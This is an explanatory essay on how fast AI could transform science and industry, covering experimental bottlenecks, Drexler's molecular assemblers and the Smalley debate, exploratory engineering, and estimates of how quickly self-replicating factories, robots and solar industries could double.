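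The evidence that intelligence isn't everything includes two studies of people. Among the highest earners in one study, cognitive ability falls slightly as income rises. The other, a well-known study of gifted children in California, rejected two future Nobel laureates because their IQs were too low. But people differ from one another much less than a superintelligence would differ from a person. The evidence also includes surveys in which AI chatbots saved Danish users about 3 per cent of their working time and American users 5.4 per cent. The American survey dates from 2024, before AI systems could carry out long tasks by themselves.

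The ceiling holds only while physical output stays fixed. A reader of Körding and Marinescu's article objected that intelligence could design robots and the factories to make them. Körding and Marinescu consider cheap robots in their paper, but they think robots are improving much more slowly than AI. How right they are depends on how fast machines can build other machines, which is a separate question from how much machines can find out.

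### Mathematics and biology in 2026

AI has recently advanced mathematics very quickly. Brunner and colleagues describe a "recent flood" of breakthroughs, and Genewein and colleagues mention a proof about the equations of fluid flow and hundreds of manuscripts that an AI produced in one batch. AI had translated many of these into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. These achievements required no new measurements. A mathematician can test an idea by writing a proof, and a reader can check the proof without waiting for an experiment.

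The work on 3SAT shows how fast this can go. According to Brunner and colleagues, OpenAI announced its refutation on 26 October. Majdoddin finished a paper of more than 50 pages on Anthropic's algorithm by 30 October. He chose the questions, used Anthropic's Claude models to search the literature, develop the proofs, run the calculations and draft the text, and took responsibility for the answers. By November other researchers were building on the results.

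The list in Genewein and colleagues has one medical example, in which AI agents propose new uses for existing drugs and compete to find the best hypothesis. A computer can speed up that part of the research, but somebody still has to test the winning hypothesis on cells, and later on patients. Genewein and colleagues compiled the list to illustrate what might become cheap, so it isn't a fair sample of what AI has done in science. But it is what one would expect if Kelly and Amodei are right that experiments hold biology back.

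The best case for AI in biology is AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes proteins fold into. Its creators won a Nobel Prize in 2024, and Amodei points out that it did much better than decades of careful physical modelling. So one step of the scenario that Kelly mocked has largely come true, at least for natural proteins. But AlphaFold relied on experiments, learning from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over about half a century. Where nobody has collected such data, a similar system has much less to learn from.

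### Doing fewer experiments

A more intelligent experimenter can often learn the same thing from far fewer experiments. Suppose one of 1,000 samples contains a toxin, and a test strip takes a week to change colour. Testing the samples one after another could take 19 years. Testing them all at once takes a week and 1,000 strips. But ten strips are enough if the experimenter numbers the samples in binary and matches each strip to one digit position. The experimenter puts a drop of each sample on the strips for the positions where its number has a 1. A week later, the strips that have changed colour show which digits of the toxic sample's number are 1, and the rest are 0.

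Nine strips would be too few under any design, because nine yes-or-no results have only 512 possible patterns. This is the same limit Yudkowsky describes. No design could get the answer from these strips in less than a week either, so a faster answer would require a new kind of test. Amodei hopes that AI will invent better methods of this sort, and the tools he lists from the history of biology show that people have often done so.

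Parallel experiments help only when researchers know in advance what to test. Suppose a project needs ten successive rounds, each with a month of thinking and a month of growing cells, for a total of 20 months. If the thinking becomes instantaneous, the project still takes ten months. If better design instead cuts the number of rounds to three, the project takes six months, so in this example better design saves more time than instantaneous thinking. With both changes, the project takes three months, which is nearly seven times as fast as the original.

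Simulations can replace some experiments. As Kelly points out, researchers must still test a simulation against the real thing, at the speed of the real thing, but they don't have to repeat all the testing each time they use it. Aircraft engineers can compare thousands of wing shapes on a computer and build physical models of only a few, because earlier tests showed when to trust the program. A simulation helps less when researchers don't know which processes to include. That is often the problem in biology, where Amodei complains of 10,000 other things going on besides the effect he wants to measure.

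Trials of better treatments would also be smaller. Amodei attributes much of the slowness of clinical trials to the need to evaluate drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, so researchers need many patients to distinguish the benefit from chance. As a rule, a drug with ten times the effect needs about a hundredth as many patients. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough.

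Even a small trial can take a long time if the effect is slow to appear. Amodei wants biomarkers for ageing, measurements such as a blood test that would show within months whether a treatment is slowing it. But researchers would have to establish that such a measurement predicts how long people live. He admits that medicine might double the human lifespan within his 5-to-10-year timeframe without anyone yet being able to tell.

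## Molecular manufacturing and how engineers test a claim about future technology

Even a complete theory of chemistry would not put atoms in place, so the fullest version of the singularity argument relies on a machine, the molecular assembler, to turn knowledge into products. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed it in his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he wrote that assemblers would let people "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, quotes this phrase in its review of the idea. Taken literally, it means that people would overcome nearly every engineering limit while still obeying every physical limit.

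### What an assembler would do

In the 1986 design, which Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote at length, an assembler is smaller than a living cell and has a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. It works like a factory robot:

1. A conveyor delivers a small, reactive group of atoms to the arm.
2. A device reads the next instruction from a tape, a long molecule whose bumps carry information like the holes in a punched paper tape.
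3. The arm moves to the right position and presses the atoms against the unfinished product, where a chemical reaction bonds them.
4. The arm changes its tool if necessary, and the cycle starts again.

Drexler assumed a million cycles a second. This is less extreme than it sounds, because an arm fifty million times shorter than a human arm can swing back and forth about fifty million times as often. Some enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living cells, process almost a million molecules a second.

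Even at that speed, a single assembler would take too long to make anything big enough to see. A gram of diamond contains 5 × 10²² atoms, so an arm that placed one atom at a time would need about 1.6 billion years to build it. Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) describes a factory that fits on a desk. Small machines turn organic molecules into parts, and larger machines join those parts into bigger ones, producing an object of about a kilogram after ten stages. According to Freitas and Merkle, the factory would also weigh about a kilogram and would take about an hour to make the object.

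Placing a kilogram of carbon atoms in an hour would take roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁶ arms, each handling a million atoms a second. Together the arms would weigh a little over two grams, based on the mass Freitas (1999) estimates for one arm in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*. So the factory's output is not surprising if the arms work as fast as Drexler assumed.

The factory would still need power and cooling. Freitas estimates that methods engineers can readily envision would use about 10⁸ joules, or 28 kilowatt-hours, per kilogram of product. A factory that made a kilogram in an hour would therefore give off as much heat as fourteen electric kettles. A bacterium uses about half as much energy per kilogram to copy itself, according to figures in Freitas and Merkle. Drexler thought that nearly reversible reactions might cut the energy use a thousandfold, but Freitas reports Merkle's remark that essentially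 all current proposals waste a lot of energy. In one design, the first stages even produce surplus energy, because they make diamond from hydrocarbons and oxygen and burn part of the raw material in the process.

Raw materials such as propane would cost perhaps 10 to 50 cents a kilogram, and Freitas and Merkle expect this to be the main production cost once the technology is mature. But rearranging atoms doesn't turn one element into another, so a factory can't make copper wire unless somebody supplies copper. Freitas and Merkle also report that Drexler admitted assemblers could not build everything that could exist. A structure may be stable when finished but fall apart at every earlier stage, like a stone arch built without scaffolding.

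### The argument about fingers

Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize for the discovery of hollow carbon molecules, asked in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001) how soon Drexler's robots would arrive. He answered "never", arguing that putting every atom in its place would require "magic fingers". The main passages, which Finney (2001) posted to a mailing list, give two reasons. The first is that a chemical bond depends on all the atoms nearby, not just the two it joins, so a robot controlling a reaction would have to hold each of those atoms with a separate finger. The reaction takes place in a space about one nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) across, and fingers made of atoms are too fat to fit. The second is that the fingers are too sticky, so the atom they are moving will often stay attached to them.

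Drexler replied that nobody had proposed such fingers. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the exchange of letters in which he pointed to enzymes and to ribosomes, the structures that build proteins in cells. Both bring molecules together in the right position without gripping each atom. The atoms within a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours during a reaction, so a machine has to control only where the molecule goes and which way it faces. Drexler also quoted Smalley's own remark, similar to Clarke's first law, that a scientist who calls something impossible is probably wrong.

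Smalley then changed his objection. If the assembler used something like an enzyme, he wrote, it would need water, and nobody can make steel, copper or a silicon crystal that way. If it worked without water, Drexler would have to explain a kind of chemistry "that has eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would hold molecules in the best position to react and keep apart any that might react wrongly.

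In his last letter, Smalley granted that a robot arm could make two molecules react by pushing them together, but said the reaction would usually be the wrong one. He said he had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very few reactions would work reliably. He accused Drexler of living in "a pretend world" and of having scared children. He also took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as an implicit admission that the idea could not work.

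The argument about fingers rules out only a machine that nobody had proposed. The argument about water is also too strong, because industry already grows diamond and silicon films from gases. In Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler says he knew of scientists who endorsed Smalley's conclusions but none who would endorse this argument. The lack of a construction plan doesn't show that something is impossible, since the same reasoning would have ruled out Babbage's computer.

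But Smalley makes a good point about the short list of reactions. A factory that can perform only three reactions reliably can't make most things, however fast it works. Chemists can't tell how long the list is from the general laws of physics alone. They have to calculate each reaction and then try it.

### Heat and sticky surfaces

The physicist Richard Jones makes a different case in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004). He starts from the popular picture of a tiny submarine that travels through the blood and repairs the body. At that size, water resists motion like thick syrup. Water molecules would constantly knock the submarine about and bend its parts, and it would probably stick to the first surface it touched. Cells work well under these conditions because evolution has adapted them to use the shaking and stickiness. Random motion brings their molecules together,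 and attraction between surfaces helps those molecules assemble.

Drexler's factory would do its chemistry in a vacuum, so the submarine's troubles with water don't apply there. But its arms would still vibrate with heat. The typical distance by which heat moves the tip of an arm from its intended position in any one direction is

σ = √(kT/s)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and s the arm's stiffness, or how much force it takes to push the tip a given distance. At room temperature, a stiffness of 25 newtons per metre gives 0.013 nanometres, less than a tenth of the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond. If a reaction goes wrong whenever the tip strays by 0.1 nanometres towards a particular neighbour, this arm fails about four times in 10¹⁵ attempts. An arm a fifth as stiff fails about once in 4,000. Drexler's designs depend on short, thick arms made of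 diamond-like material for this reason, and his claimed error rate of one in 10¹⁵ is plausible if somebody can build arms that stiff.

A reply in the online discussion *The hard limits of hard nanotech* notes that scanning probe microscopes, which move an extremely sharp tip over a surface, have positioned that tip with atomic precision at room temperature for decades. This shows that heat doesn't rule out such precision. It is weaker evidence about the molecular-scale arms Drexler proposed, because only the tip of the microscope is tiny and the rest of the instrument is large.

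Jones objects to Drexler's approach because of engineering limits, and does not think it contradicts any law of physics. He argues that moving parts will be hard to make precise enough and will tend to stick together, and that no industry has a strong reason to pay for solving these problems. He judges Drexler's approach the least likely of the routes to advanced molecular machines to deliver results. Yet Foresight Institute's *Which ways to advanced nanotechnology* reports that when Jones wrote for IEEE Spectrum's special report on the singularity, its contents page included the claim that tiny medical robots "violate the laws of physics".

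### What people have built

The US Congress asked the National Academies whether manufacturers could make materials and devices by molecular self-assembly, in which molecules join up by themselves. The review committee also chose to consider the broader question of whether factories like Drexler's could build complex products with molecular precision. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science but that many key ideas had no experimental support. The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such factories would eventually be. It also warned that calculating that a structure would be stable doesn't show how to build it. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments that link to the theory.

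Researchers could already move single atoms. In 1990 a team at IBM spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on a nickel surface cooled to 4 degrees above absolute zero. In 2003 a Japanese group working at 78 degrees above absolute zero used the tip of a probe microscope to lift individual silicon atoms out of a surface and put them back. By 2004 a team in Australia could place single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal.

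Later machines are more elaborate, but most are extremely slow compared with the arm in *Nanosystems*:

| Machine | What it moves or joins | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler's arm (calculated) | Groups of a few atoms | 1,000,000 a second |
| Ribosome in a bacterium | Amino acids, the units of proteins | About 20 a second |
| Synthetic molecular machine, Manchester, 2013 | Three amino acids in a fixed order | About one every 12 hours |
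| Atomic memory, Delft, 2016 | Gaps in a layer of chlorine atoms, storing about 8,000 bits | Minutes for each 64 bits |
| Arm made of DNA, Munich, 2018 | Its own 25-nanometre length | Milliseconds for each move |

Accuracy matters as much as speed. A ribosome picks the wrong amino acid about once in every 1,000 to 10,000 additions. The smallest assembler in *Nanosystems* has about 20 million atoms, so a machine that placed them one by one as accurately as the best ribosomes would make about 2,000 mistakes per copy. Freitas and Merkle say that this assembler could tolerate an error rate of one in 100 million. At that rate, about 82 per cent of copies would have no errors.

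In a large product, some errors are certain. Drexler wrote in 1991 that with one error in a trillion, large products could have "just a few atoms out of place". At that rate, a kilogram of diamond would have about 50 trillion atoms out of place, and at his later figure of one in 10¹⁵ it would still have about 50 billion. A well-designed product could tolerate these errors because they would be a tiny fraction of the whole, but the factory would need spare parts and ways of finding faults.

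*A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, a sympathetic account by Rintamaki (2024), says the book's mathematics works well enough "to be interesting" but that researchers have published only a handful of relevant experiments. Rintamaki lists five milestones: a reaction driven by mechanical positioning, a three-dimensional structure built that way, a motor, an assembler, and an object large enough to see. He counts only the first as achieved. A 2008 theoretical study described a set of tools for building diamond atom by atom, but he found no published experiment that directly followed up on it.

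Progress has been better on the route Drexler proposed first. In a 1981 paper, he argued that people who could design proteins could use them to build molecular machines that position other molecules. Biochemists can now design proteins that never existed in nature, and AI has already sped up this work. David Baker received his share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design, and AlphaFold's creators received the rest. But a designed protein, like a structure folded from DNA, is still very far from a programmable factory for large objects.

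Chipmakers are approaching the atomic scale from the other direction, by cutting finer and finer patterns into silicon. The National Research Council calculated that if the smallest dimension kept halving every five years, industry would reach single atoms in about 40 years. On that schedule, the 90-nanometre wires of 2006 would now be about 6 nanometres wide. The narrowest wires in today's best chips are roughly twice that width, even though manufacturers call the process "2-nanometre".

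### Exploratory engineering

Drexler calls his method exploratory engineering. It uses only known physics to show that a device nobody can yet build could work. The engineer chooses a specific design and leaves wide margins wherever a number is uncertain. The calculated performance is a lower bound on what future devices could achieve, because later designers may find something better.

His 1986 calculation of how long an assembler would take to copy itself is a simple example. He added up the arms, tape readers, chemical processors and a small computer, and got fewer than 150 million atoms. He then assumed a billion, and ignored the extra speed of having several arms. At a million atoms a second, copying takes a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes. The conclusion would hold even if his count were too low by a factor of six. But the calculation assumes that every part works, so the extra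 atoms don't help if the arm can't perform one of the necessary reactions.

The method has had some notable successes. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for the speed a rocket can reach:

v = u ln(M/m)

Here u is the speed at which the exhaust leaves the rocket, M is the rocket's mass with fuel and m its mass without. Escaping the Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres a second. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres a second, so a rocket must start with about 12 tons for each ton that escapes, if we ignore air resistance and the extra fuel it burns while climbing against gravity. Gunpowder gives an exhaust speed of about one kilometre a second, so the rocket would have to start with 73,000 tons for each ton that escapes. Tsiolkovsky concluded that liquid fuels could carry a rocket away from the Earth and gunpowder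 couldn't. He had answered Professor Bickerton's objection 23 years before Bickerton made it, and 41 years before a rocket reached space.

In 1945 Clarke proposed using satellites to relay radio signals around the world. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth in the time the Earth takes to turn, so it stays above the same spot. It has a line of sight to about 163 degrees of longitude along the equator. Three satellites need to cover only 120 degrees each, and together they reach everywhere except the regions around the poles. The first satellite to stay fixed over one point was launched 19 years after Clarke's proposal. He was right about the orbit, which follows from the law of gravity. That law doesn't determine what equipment people will put there, and he wrongly expected space stations with crews rather than unmanned satellites.

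In both cases the calculation did not show who would build the device, how, or when. Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, from a book that Drexler co-wrote in 1991, likewise says that the behaviour of molecular machines can be calculated but that people can only guess at timetables. The National Research Council compared Drexler's work with Tsiolkovsky's and with studies of a space elevator, a cable from the ground into orbit. Nobody has built a space elevator, which would need a material stronger than anyone can yet make in such lengths.

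Detailed designs can also leave out the hardest step. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* criticizes earlier proposals for giving too little detail to estimate their difficulty. It works out the mass, power and layout of a factory with many small fabricators, but assumes that the fabricators, which would do the chemistry, already work.

### Kaku's classes of impossibility

In *Physics of the Impossible* (2008), the physicist Michio Kaku sorts technologies that seem impossible into three classes. Class I technologies are impossible today but break no known law of physics, and Kaku thinks they might arrive in some form within this century or the next. His examples include invisibility and a kind of teleportation. Class II technologies, such as time machines and faster-than-light travel, lie at the edge of what physicists understand and might take thousands or millions of years, if they are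 possible at all. Class III technologies, such as perpetual motion machines, break the known laws, so building one would require a fundamental change in our understanding of physics.

A molecular factory belongs in Class I, but we can't infer much from that about when one will be built. Kaku's dates don't follow from his physics. A device can obey every physical law and still take a thousand years to appear because the right material is missing or nobody will pay for it. What belongs in Class II also depends on how much one trusts particular theories. Clarke ruled out faster-than-light travel, but Kaku leaves it open because some solutions of Einstein's equations seem to allow shortcuts through space if negative energy exists in large enough amounts.

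### The other half of the forecast

Forecasts about superintelligence often include molecular manufacturing as an early result. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to invent technologies far faster than people could. She writes that within a year or two they will likely develop "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology".

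In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Denain and Ho separate this into two claims. The first is that AI systems will become far better than human experts soon after they automate AI research, which Denain and Ho find quite plausible. The second is that enough such systems could build these technologies in a couple of years. Denain and Ho don't reject the second claim, but they say that hardly anyone has worked out how difficult the technologies are, and that their difficulty matters unless AI can do more or less anything. Any developer would find a nuclear weapon harder to develop than an axe, for example.

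One proposed method starts with a precisely defined technology, such as a probe that can land in another star system, copy itself from local materials, and send the copies onwards at a large fraction of the speed of light. Researchers then state their assumptions about how many AI workers there are, how fast they think, how much computing each one needs, and what equipment they can operate. Finally, the researchers estimate how long those workers would take, or what resources they would need, and see how the answer changes with the assumptions.

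Economists already study how AI could affect growth, but Denain and Ho argue that you can't tell from a growth rate when a particular machine will exist. World output could rise a hundredfold before anyone sets out for another star. Comparisons with living things, such as fruit flies whose numbers double in days, show that physical things can multiply quickly, but not that factories can. Exploratory engineers have come closer to an answer, but they rarely say what would change if a billion tireless AI workers helped. Denain and Ho could think of only one public study that does, Damon Binder's design for a solar power industry that robots could expand.

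They cite Tsiolkovsky and Clarke to answer the objection that the future is too uncertain. They admit that they chose these cases to make their point, and that a full list of failed attempts might look much worse. Still, it is easier to show that there is a plausible way to build a technology than to predict when somebody will build it.

Another objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence. Denain and Ho suggest modelling something weaker, such as a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If these could develop molecular manufacturing within a few years, smarter ones surely could too. This applies exploratory engineering to the workforce, and it again gives only a lower bound, so a superintelligence might succeed even if the billion experts would fail. But people who believe it would succeed would have to say which extra ability makes the difference.

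How long molecular manufacturing would take to develop, as with advances in biology, would depend largely on how many experiments must be done in sequence. Researchers can't choose a tool for the second layer of atoms, for example, until they know what the first layer looks like. Two years leaves room for 24 rounds if each takes a month, and for about 700 if each takes a day. Nobody has published a good estimate of the number of rounds, so both Cotra's "year or two" and any confident claim that it would take a century are guesses.

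### A checklist

These sources suggest five questions to ask about any proposed technology:

1. Can its supporters say exactly what it does, how fast, and what it takes in?
2. Does it obey the known laws of physics, including those on energy and materials?
3. Would it still work if the uncertain numbers were much worse than expected?
4. Has anybody demonstrated the step that everything else depends on?
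5. Is there a series of machines, each able to help build the next, that leads from existing tools to the finished device?

If the answer to the second question is "no", the device is impossible unless the physics is wrong. If the only "no" is to one of the last two questions, building the device may be a real engineering problem, but nobody can put a reliable date on it.

In 1945 Clarke's satellites did well on this test. He had specified the orbit and the number of satellites, the law of gravity allowed them, and sunlight could power them. Each satellite's signal could reach a third more of the equator than it had to cover. German rockets had reached space the year before. None had put anything into orbit, but larger rockets with several stages were an obvious next step.

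Suppose an inventor offers a relay that lets people on Earth and Mars talk without delay. We can say exactly what the device does, so it passes the first question. It fails the second because no signal travels faster than light, and neither better components nor a billion AI engineers would change that.

As far as anyone has shown, Drexler's desktop factory passes the first two questions. It passes the third in theory, provided its reactions work, but researchers have demonstrated the key step for only a few reactions. For the fifth, Drexler outlined a series of stages in his 2003 letter to Smalley. Molecules would first assemble themselves into simple machines in water, and these would help build more precise machines until the work could move into a vacuum, but nobody has got past the early stages.

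## How fast factories, chips and materials could multiply

Even without molecular machines, ordinary factories could transform the physical world if they made robots that built more factories. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call this process an industrial explosion. A large group of factories would make parts and machines for one another until together they had produced a second set of everything, including the robots, so no single robot would have to copy itself.

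Whether machines could transform the world within years depends mainly on how long a set of factories takes to copy itself. Twenty doublings multiply the number of factories by about a million, which takes 20 years at one doubling a year and 20 months at one a month. The size of the first batch matters much less, because starting with a hundred times as many factories saves fewer than seven doublings.

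Davidson and Hadshar expect three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Then robots replace the workers and start to multiply. Finally, very small machines take over, because small things are quicker to build. They call their paper a rough research note and don't claim much confidence in its numbers.

### Estimates from existing factories

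The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. To estimate how fast robots could multiply by themselves, Davidson and Hadshar compare the value of what American manufacturers produce in a year with the value of their buildings and equipment. The output is worth about half as much, which suggests a doubling time of two years. They shorten this to a year or less because robots can work at night and AI could run the factories better. Elsewhere in the note they give a more cautious estimate, "on the order of a few years".

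They also expect the doubling time to shrink. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled a few times, and they estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, twenty doublings take just under six years, and each of the last two takes less than six days. The pattern has to stop at some point, because otherwise the number of robots would become infinite after six years. It may stop early, because the industrial data are about costs, and a cheaper factory isn't necessarily quicker to build.

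Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the charitable funder Coefficient Giving, makes a more detailed estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with other tables that list the equipment each industry owns.

Suppose a workshop has a million dollars' worth of machines. In a year it makes new machines worth $800,000, after paying for materials and energy, and $100,000 worth of its old ones wear out. If it keeps everything it makes, its stock grows at a continuously compounded rate of 0.7 a year and doubles in about 12 months. John von Neumann worked out how to do this calculation for a whole economy, by finding the mix of industries in which all of them can grow at the same rate while supplying what the others need.

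Binder applies it to an economy in which machines do all the work using the production methods of 2017. The first part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows how the result changes as he adds costs. He assumes the factories run day and night, with realistic pauses for maintenance. Each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
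| Free labour | 10 months |
| Robots and chips to replace the workers | 10½ months |
| Mines and fuel supplies that need twice as much equipment | 12 months |
| Average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings | 14 months |
| People consuming part of the output | 26 months |

The tables record what real companies bought, so Binder's estimate includes the costs, at 2017 rates, of purifying materials, throwing away faulty parts and ordering spares. He also calculates that if machines wore out faster because they ran longer, with wear rising in proportion to output, the growth rate would fall by only 2.5 percentage points.

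As ores get poorer over the first several doublings, Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two to three times as much equipment for each ton of metal. This barely slows the economy, because mining is only about 1 per cent of output. Oil is a bigger problem, because building four times today's stock of factories and equipment would use up most oil reserves. An economy that switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would double in closer to two years than one.

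Most of the uncertainty is in the assumption that AI and robots can do every job, including repairs. Binder's main estimate uses a $30,000 robot. He writes that making robots and chips ten times as expensive would not affect growth significantly, but in his longer calculation it lengthens the doubling time from 10½ months to 18, which is still fast. Binder is right that economists who expect slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, but that prediction may well be correct.

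The first doubling would also take longer. Machinery now makes up about 1 per cent of American output, compared with 17 per cent in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Machine tools are scarce, and hardly any robots exist that could build more robots. He expects overall production to take several years to double, and electricity generation to double in about four years and then again in two.

Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* gives similar numbers for robots, based on sudden surges in demand such as those during the Second World War and the war in Ukraine. It estimates that if demand for robots rose in the same way, output of four-legged robots could double every 5 to 8 months, and output of more established types every 10 to 16 months. The factories would buy most of their parts from the rest of the economy, so these figures don't show how fast a self-sufficient industry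 could grow. Building a new factory takes 6 to 9 months at best in China, and more than two years in most Western countries. To double their numbers every month, robots would have to build factories many times faster than anyone does now.

### Fruit flies, rats and algae

Davidson and Hadshar use living things to estimate the fastest that robots might be able to multiply. Some bacteria double within hours, but they have no brains and might be too simple to build complicated machines. Fruit flies have brains, and their numbers can double in days in good conditions. Rats take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

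The measured doubling times prove that no law of physics prevents a complicated object from copying itself within days. The rest of the argument is an analogy between living things and machines. A fruit fly eats fruit, in which a plant has already made the sugars and most of the other molecules the fly needs, so it has no equivalent of mining ore or refining metal. Robots could also multiply quickly if they were supplied with finished motors and chips.

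Algae are a better comparison because they start from sunlight, water, carbon dioxide and minerals. The fastest still double every couple of hours. But as Binder points out, they can't generate electricity, hold up a large structure or send energy over long distances. Epoch AI's Denain and Ho add that people can argue endlessly about which organism to choose.

### A solar industry that could double in weeks

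In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder looks beyond existing production methods and calculates how fast a solar power industry could grow if energy were the only constraint. If making a panel takes 100 megajoules and the panel delivers 10 megajoules a day, it produces that much energy in ten days. An industry that runs on such panels can't double in less than about seven days, which is ten days times the natural logarithm of 2.

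His panel is a thin plastic sheet that robots roll out over the ground and fasten with steel staples. It weighs 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as an ordinary panel. On average, a square metre delivers about 40 watts and takes 4 megajoules to make, so the sheet generates the energy used to make it in a little over a day. The cables, transmission towers and batteries take much more energy to make, so the whole system, with power lines 1,000 kilometres long and batteries for the night, needs 10.4 days.

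Counting the energy needed to build the factories lengthens the shortest possible doubling time to 13 days, and adding construction delays lengthens it to 16 days. If the factories needed as much equipment as they did in 2017, the doubling time would be about 32 days. Some of the delays are hard to avoid. Refining copper takes about a week because a higher current spoils the metal, and a solar field that robots finish at sunset produces no power until morning.

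Binder designs every part to last only one year. This wastes little while the industry is doubling every 16 days, because the average panel is then just over three weeks old. But once growth stopped, robots would have to replace the entire system every year.

Some of the technology isn't ready. The panels use two layers of perovskite, a cheap material that absorbs light well, and nobody yet makes such cells on a large scale. Researchers have tested one battery catalyst for only hundreds of hours, far less than the 8,760 in a year. Binder says a simpler catalyst would lower the share of energy that the batteries return from 55 to 50 per cent, so his result doesn't depend on the less-tested one.

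The result would also hold if half of everything the industry made were faulty. The system would then take about 21 days to generate the energy used to build it, instead of 10.4, and doubling would still take weeks. But if the robots couldn't make an essential part at all, such as a working power converter, the industry would not grow.

Materials would become a problem very early. Binder estimates that a system of about 100 terawatts would need more iodine and caesium than current reserves contain. Growing to that size from 18 terawatts, the smallest system he considers, would take two and a half doublings, or 40 days at full speed. Binder suggests extracting iodine from seawater and designing panels without caesium. Both seem possible, but somebody would have to develop them and build the plants before the reserves ran out.

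Binder calculates only that energy would not prevent doubling in weeks. He assumes plenty of robots, but he thinks robots, vehicles and chips might be harder to multiply than solar panels because they need longer supply chains and more advanced factories. Molecular manufacturing might not help much. A molecular factory that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would need similar batteries and cables, so it would also take weeks to double. If it could do everything locally, Binder can't rule out doubling in several days.

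### Taking Mercury apart

In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argue that a civilisation like ours could launch self-copying probes towards every galaxy it can reach. They argue that this makes it harder to explain why we see no sign of aliens. In their main scenarios, the launches need at most about six hours of the Sun's energy output. To collect that energy, machines would build a Dyson swarm out of the planet Mercury.

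The machines launch rock from Mercury, turn it into solar collectors, and use the power from these to launch more rock. Armstrong and Sandberg make five assumptions:

1. The collectors deliver a third of the energy in the sunlight to Mercury.
2. The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface.
3. A tenth of the energy lifts material into space, and the rest goes into processing it or gets lost.
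4. Turning the material into collectors and putting them in orbit takes five years.
5. Half of the planet's material is suitable.

On these assumptions, Mercury disappears in 31 years and 85 days, most of it during the last four years.

Armstrong and Sandberg's figures imply that a collector near Mercury gathers enough energy in less than three days to launch the material for another collector of the same size. Nearly all of the 31 years therefore comes from the five-year processing time, which is an assumption. If processing took fifty years, the total would be roughly two centuries. They write that the details are "not all that important". This is true for their purpose, because even a million years is short compared with the age of the galaxy, but the details matter a lot to anyone who expects this construction within a few years of superintelligence.

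Armstrong and Sandberg also take the machines for granted, assuming that over the next few millennia people will become able to automate any task and copy anything that exists in nature. They cite a 1980 NASA design for a self-copying factory on the Moon, but nobody has built one. The fifth assumption allows roughly for unsuitable rock, but none of the five covers breakdowns or spare parts. If the first panels failed in their second year, the project would end unless somebody sent replacements.

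Heat is another difficulty. Averaged over the whole planet, the third assumption leaves about 50 megajoules per kilogram launched for processing and losses. About 8 megajoules is enough to heat a kilogram of iron until it boils away, so the machines would have to do most of the processing far from the planet. Armstrong and Sandberg mention worries about cooling Mercury's core while taking it apart.

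The launch time also depends on the size of the probes. Six hours of sunlight is enough for the launches if the part of each probe that copies itself weighs 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg chose this weight partly by comparison with acorns, the smallest of which weigh a gram and can still grow into trees. With a 500-ton machine based on a more cautious design from 1980, the same launches would take 11,400 years.

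### Wrong parts, slow boats and old machines

The programmer George Hotz expected self-improving AI to take off rapidly until he started making things. His company, comma, sells a device about as complex as a mobile phone. Writing as geohot (2026) in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, he lists what goes wrong: a supplier sends the wrong part, a component fails after 20 minutes, a chip warps in the oven that solders it to its board. He also mocks a picture of a data centre in the ocean, asking whether anyone had considered the barnacles.

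Hotz says that all these problems are manageable but that faster thinking usually wouldn't solve them sooner. Shipping from China takes three weeks regardless of the customer's intelligence. Making a chip takes three months, and people already do very little of the work.

Such delays matter more when the doubling time is shorter. Suppose every robot needs a chip that takes three months to make. If the number of robots doubles every year, chip plants have to start about 19 per cent more chips than the robot factories are using, because demand will have grown by that much by the time the chips are ready. If the number doubles every month, the plants have to start eight times as many chips as the factories are using, and if it doubles every 16 days, about 50 times as many. Hotz's three months are therefore no great obstacle to Binder's yearly doubling, but they make monthly doubling very difficult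 unless chips can be made faster.

American companies also dealt with wrong parts and faulty components in 2017, so Binder's tables include the average cost of these problems. But those companies had employees who noticed the fault, phoned the supplier and improvised a repair. Binder assumes that AI and robots will do this just as well.

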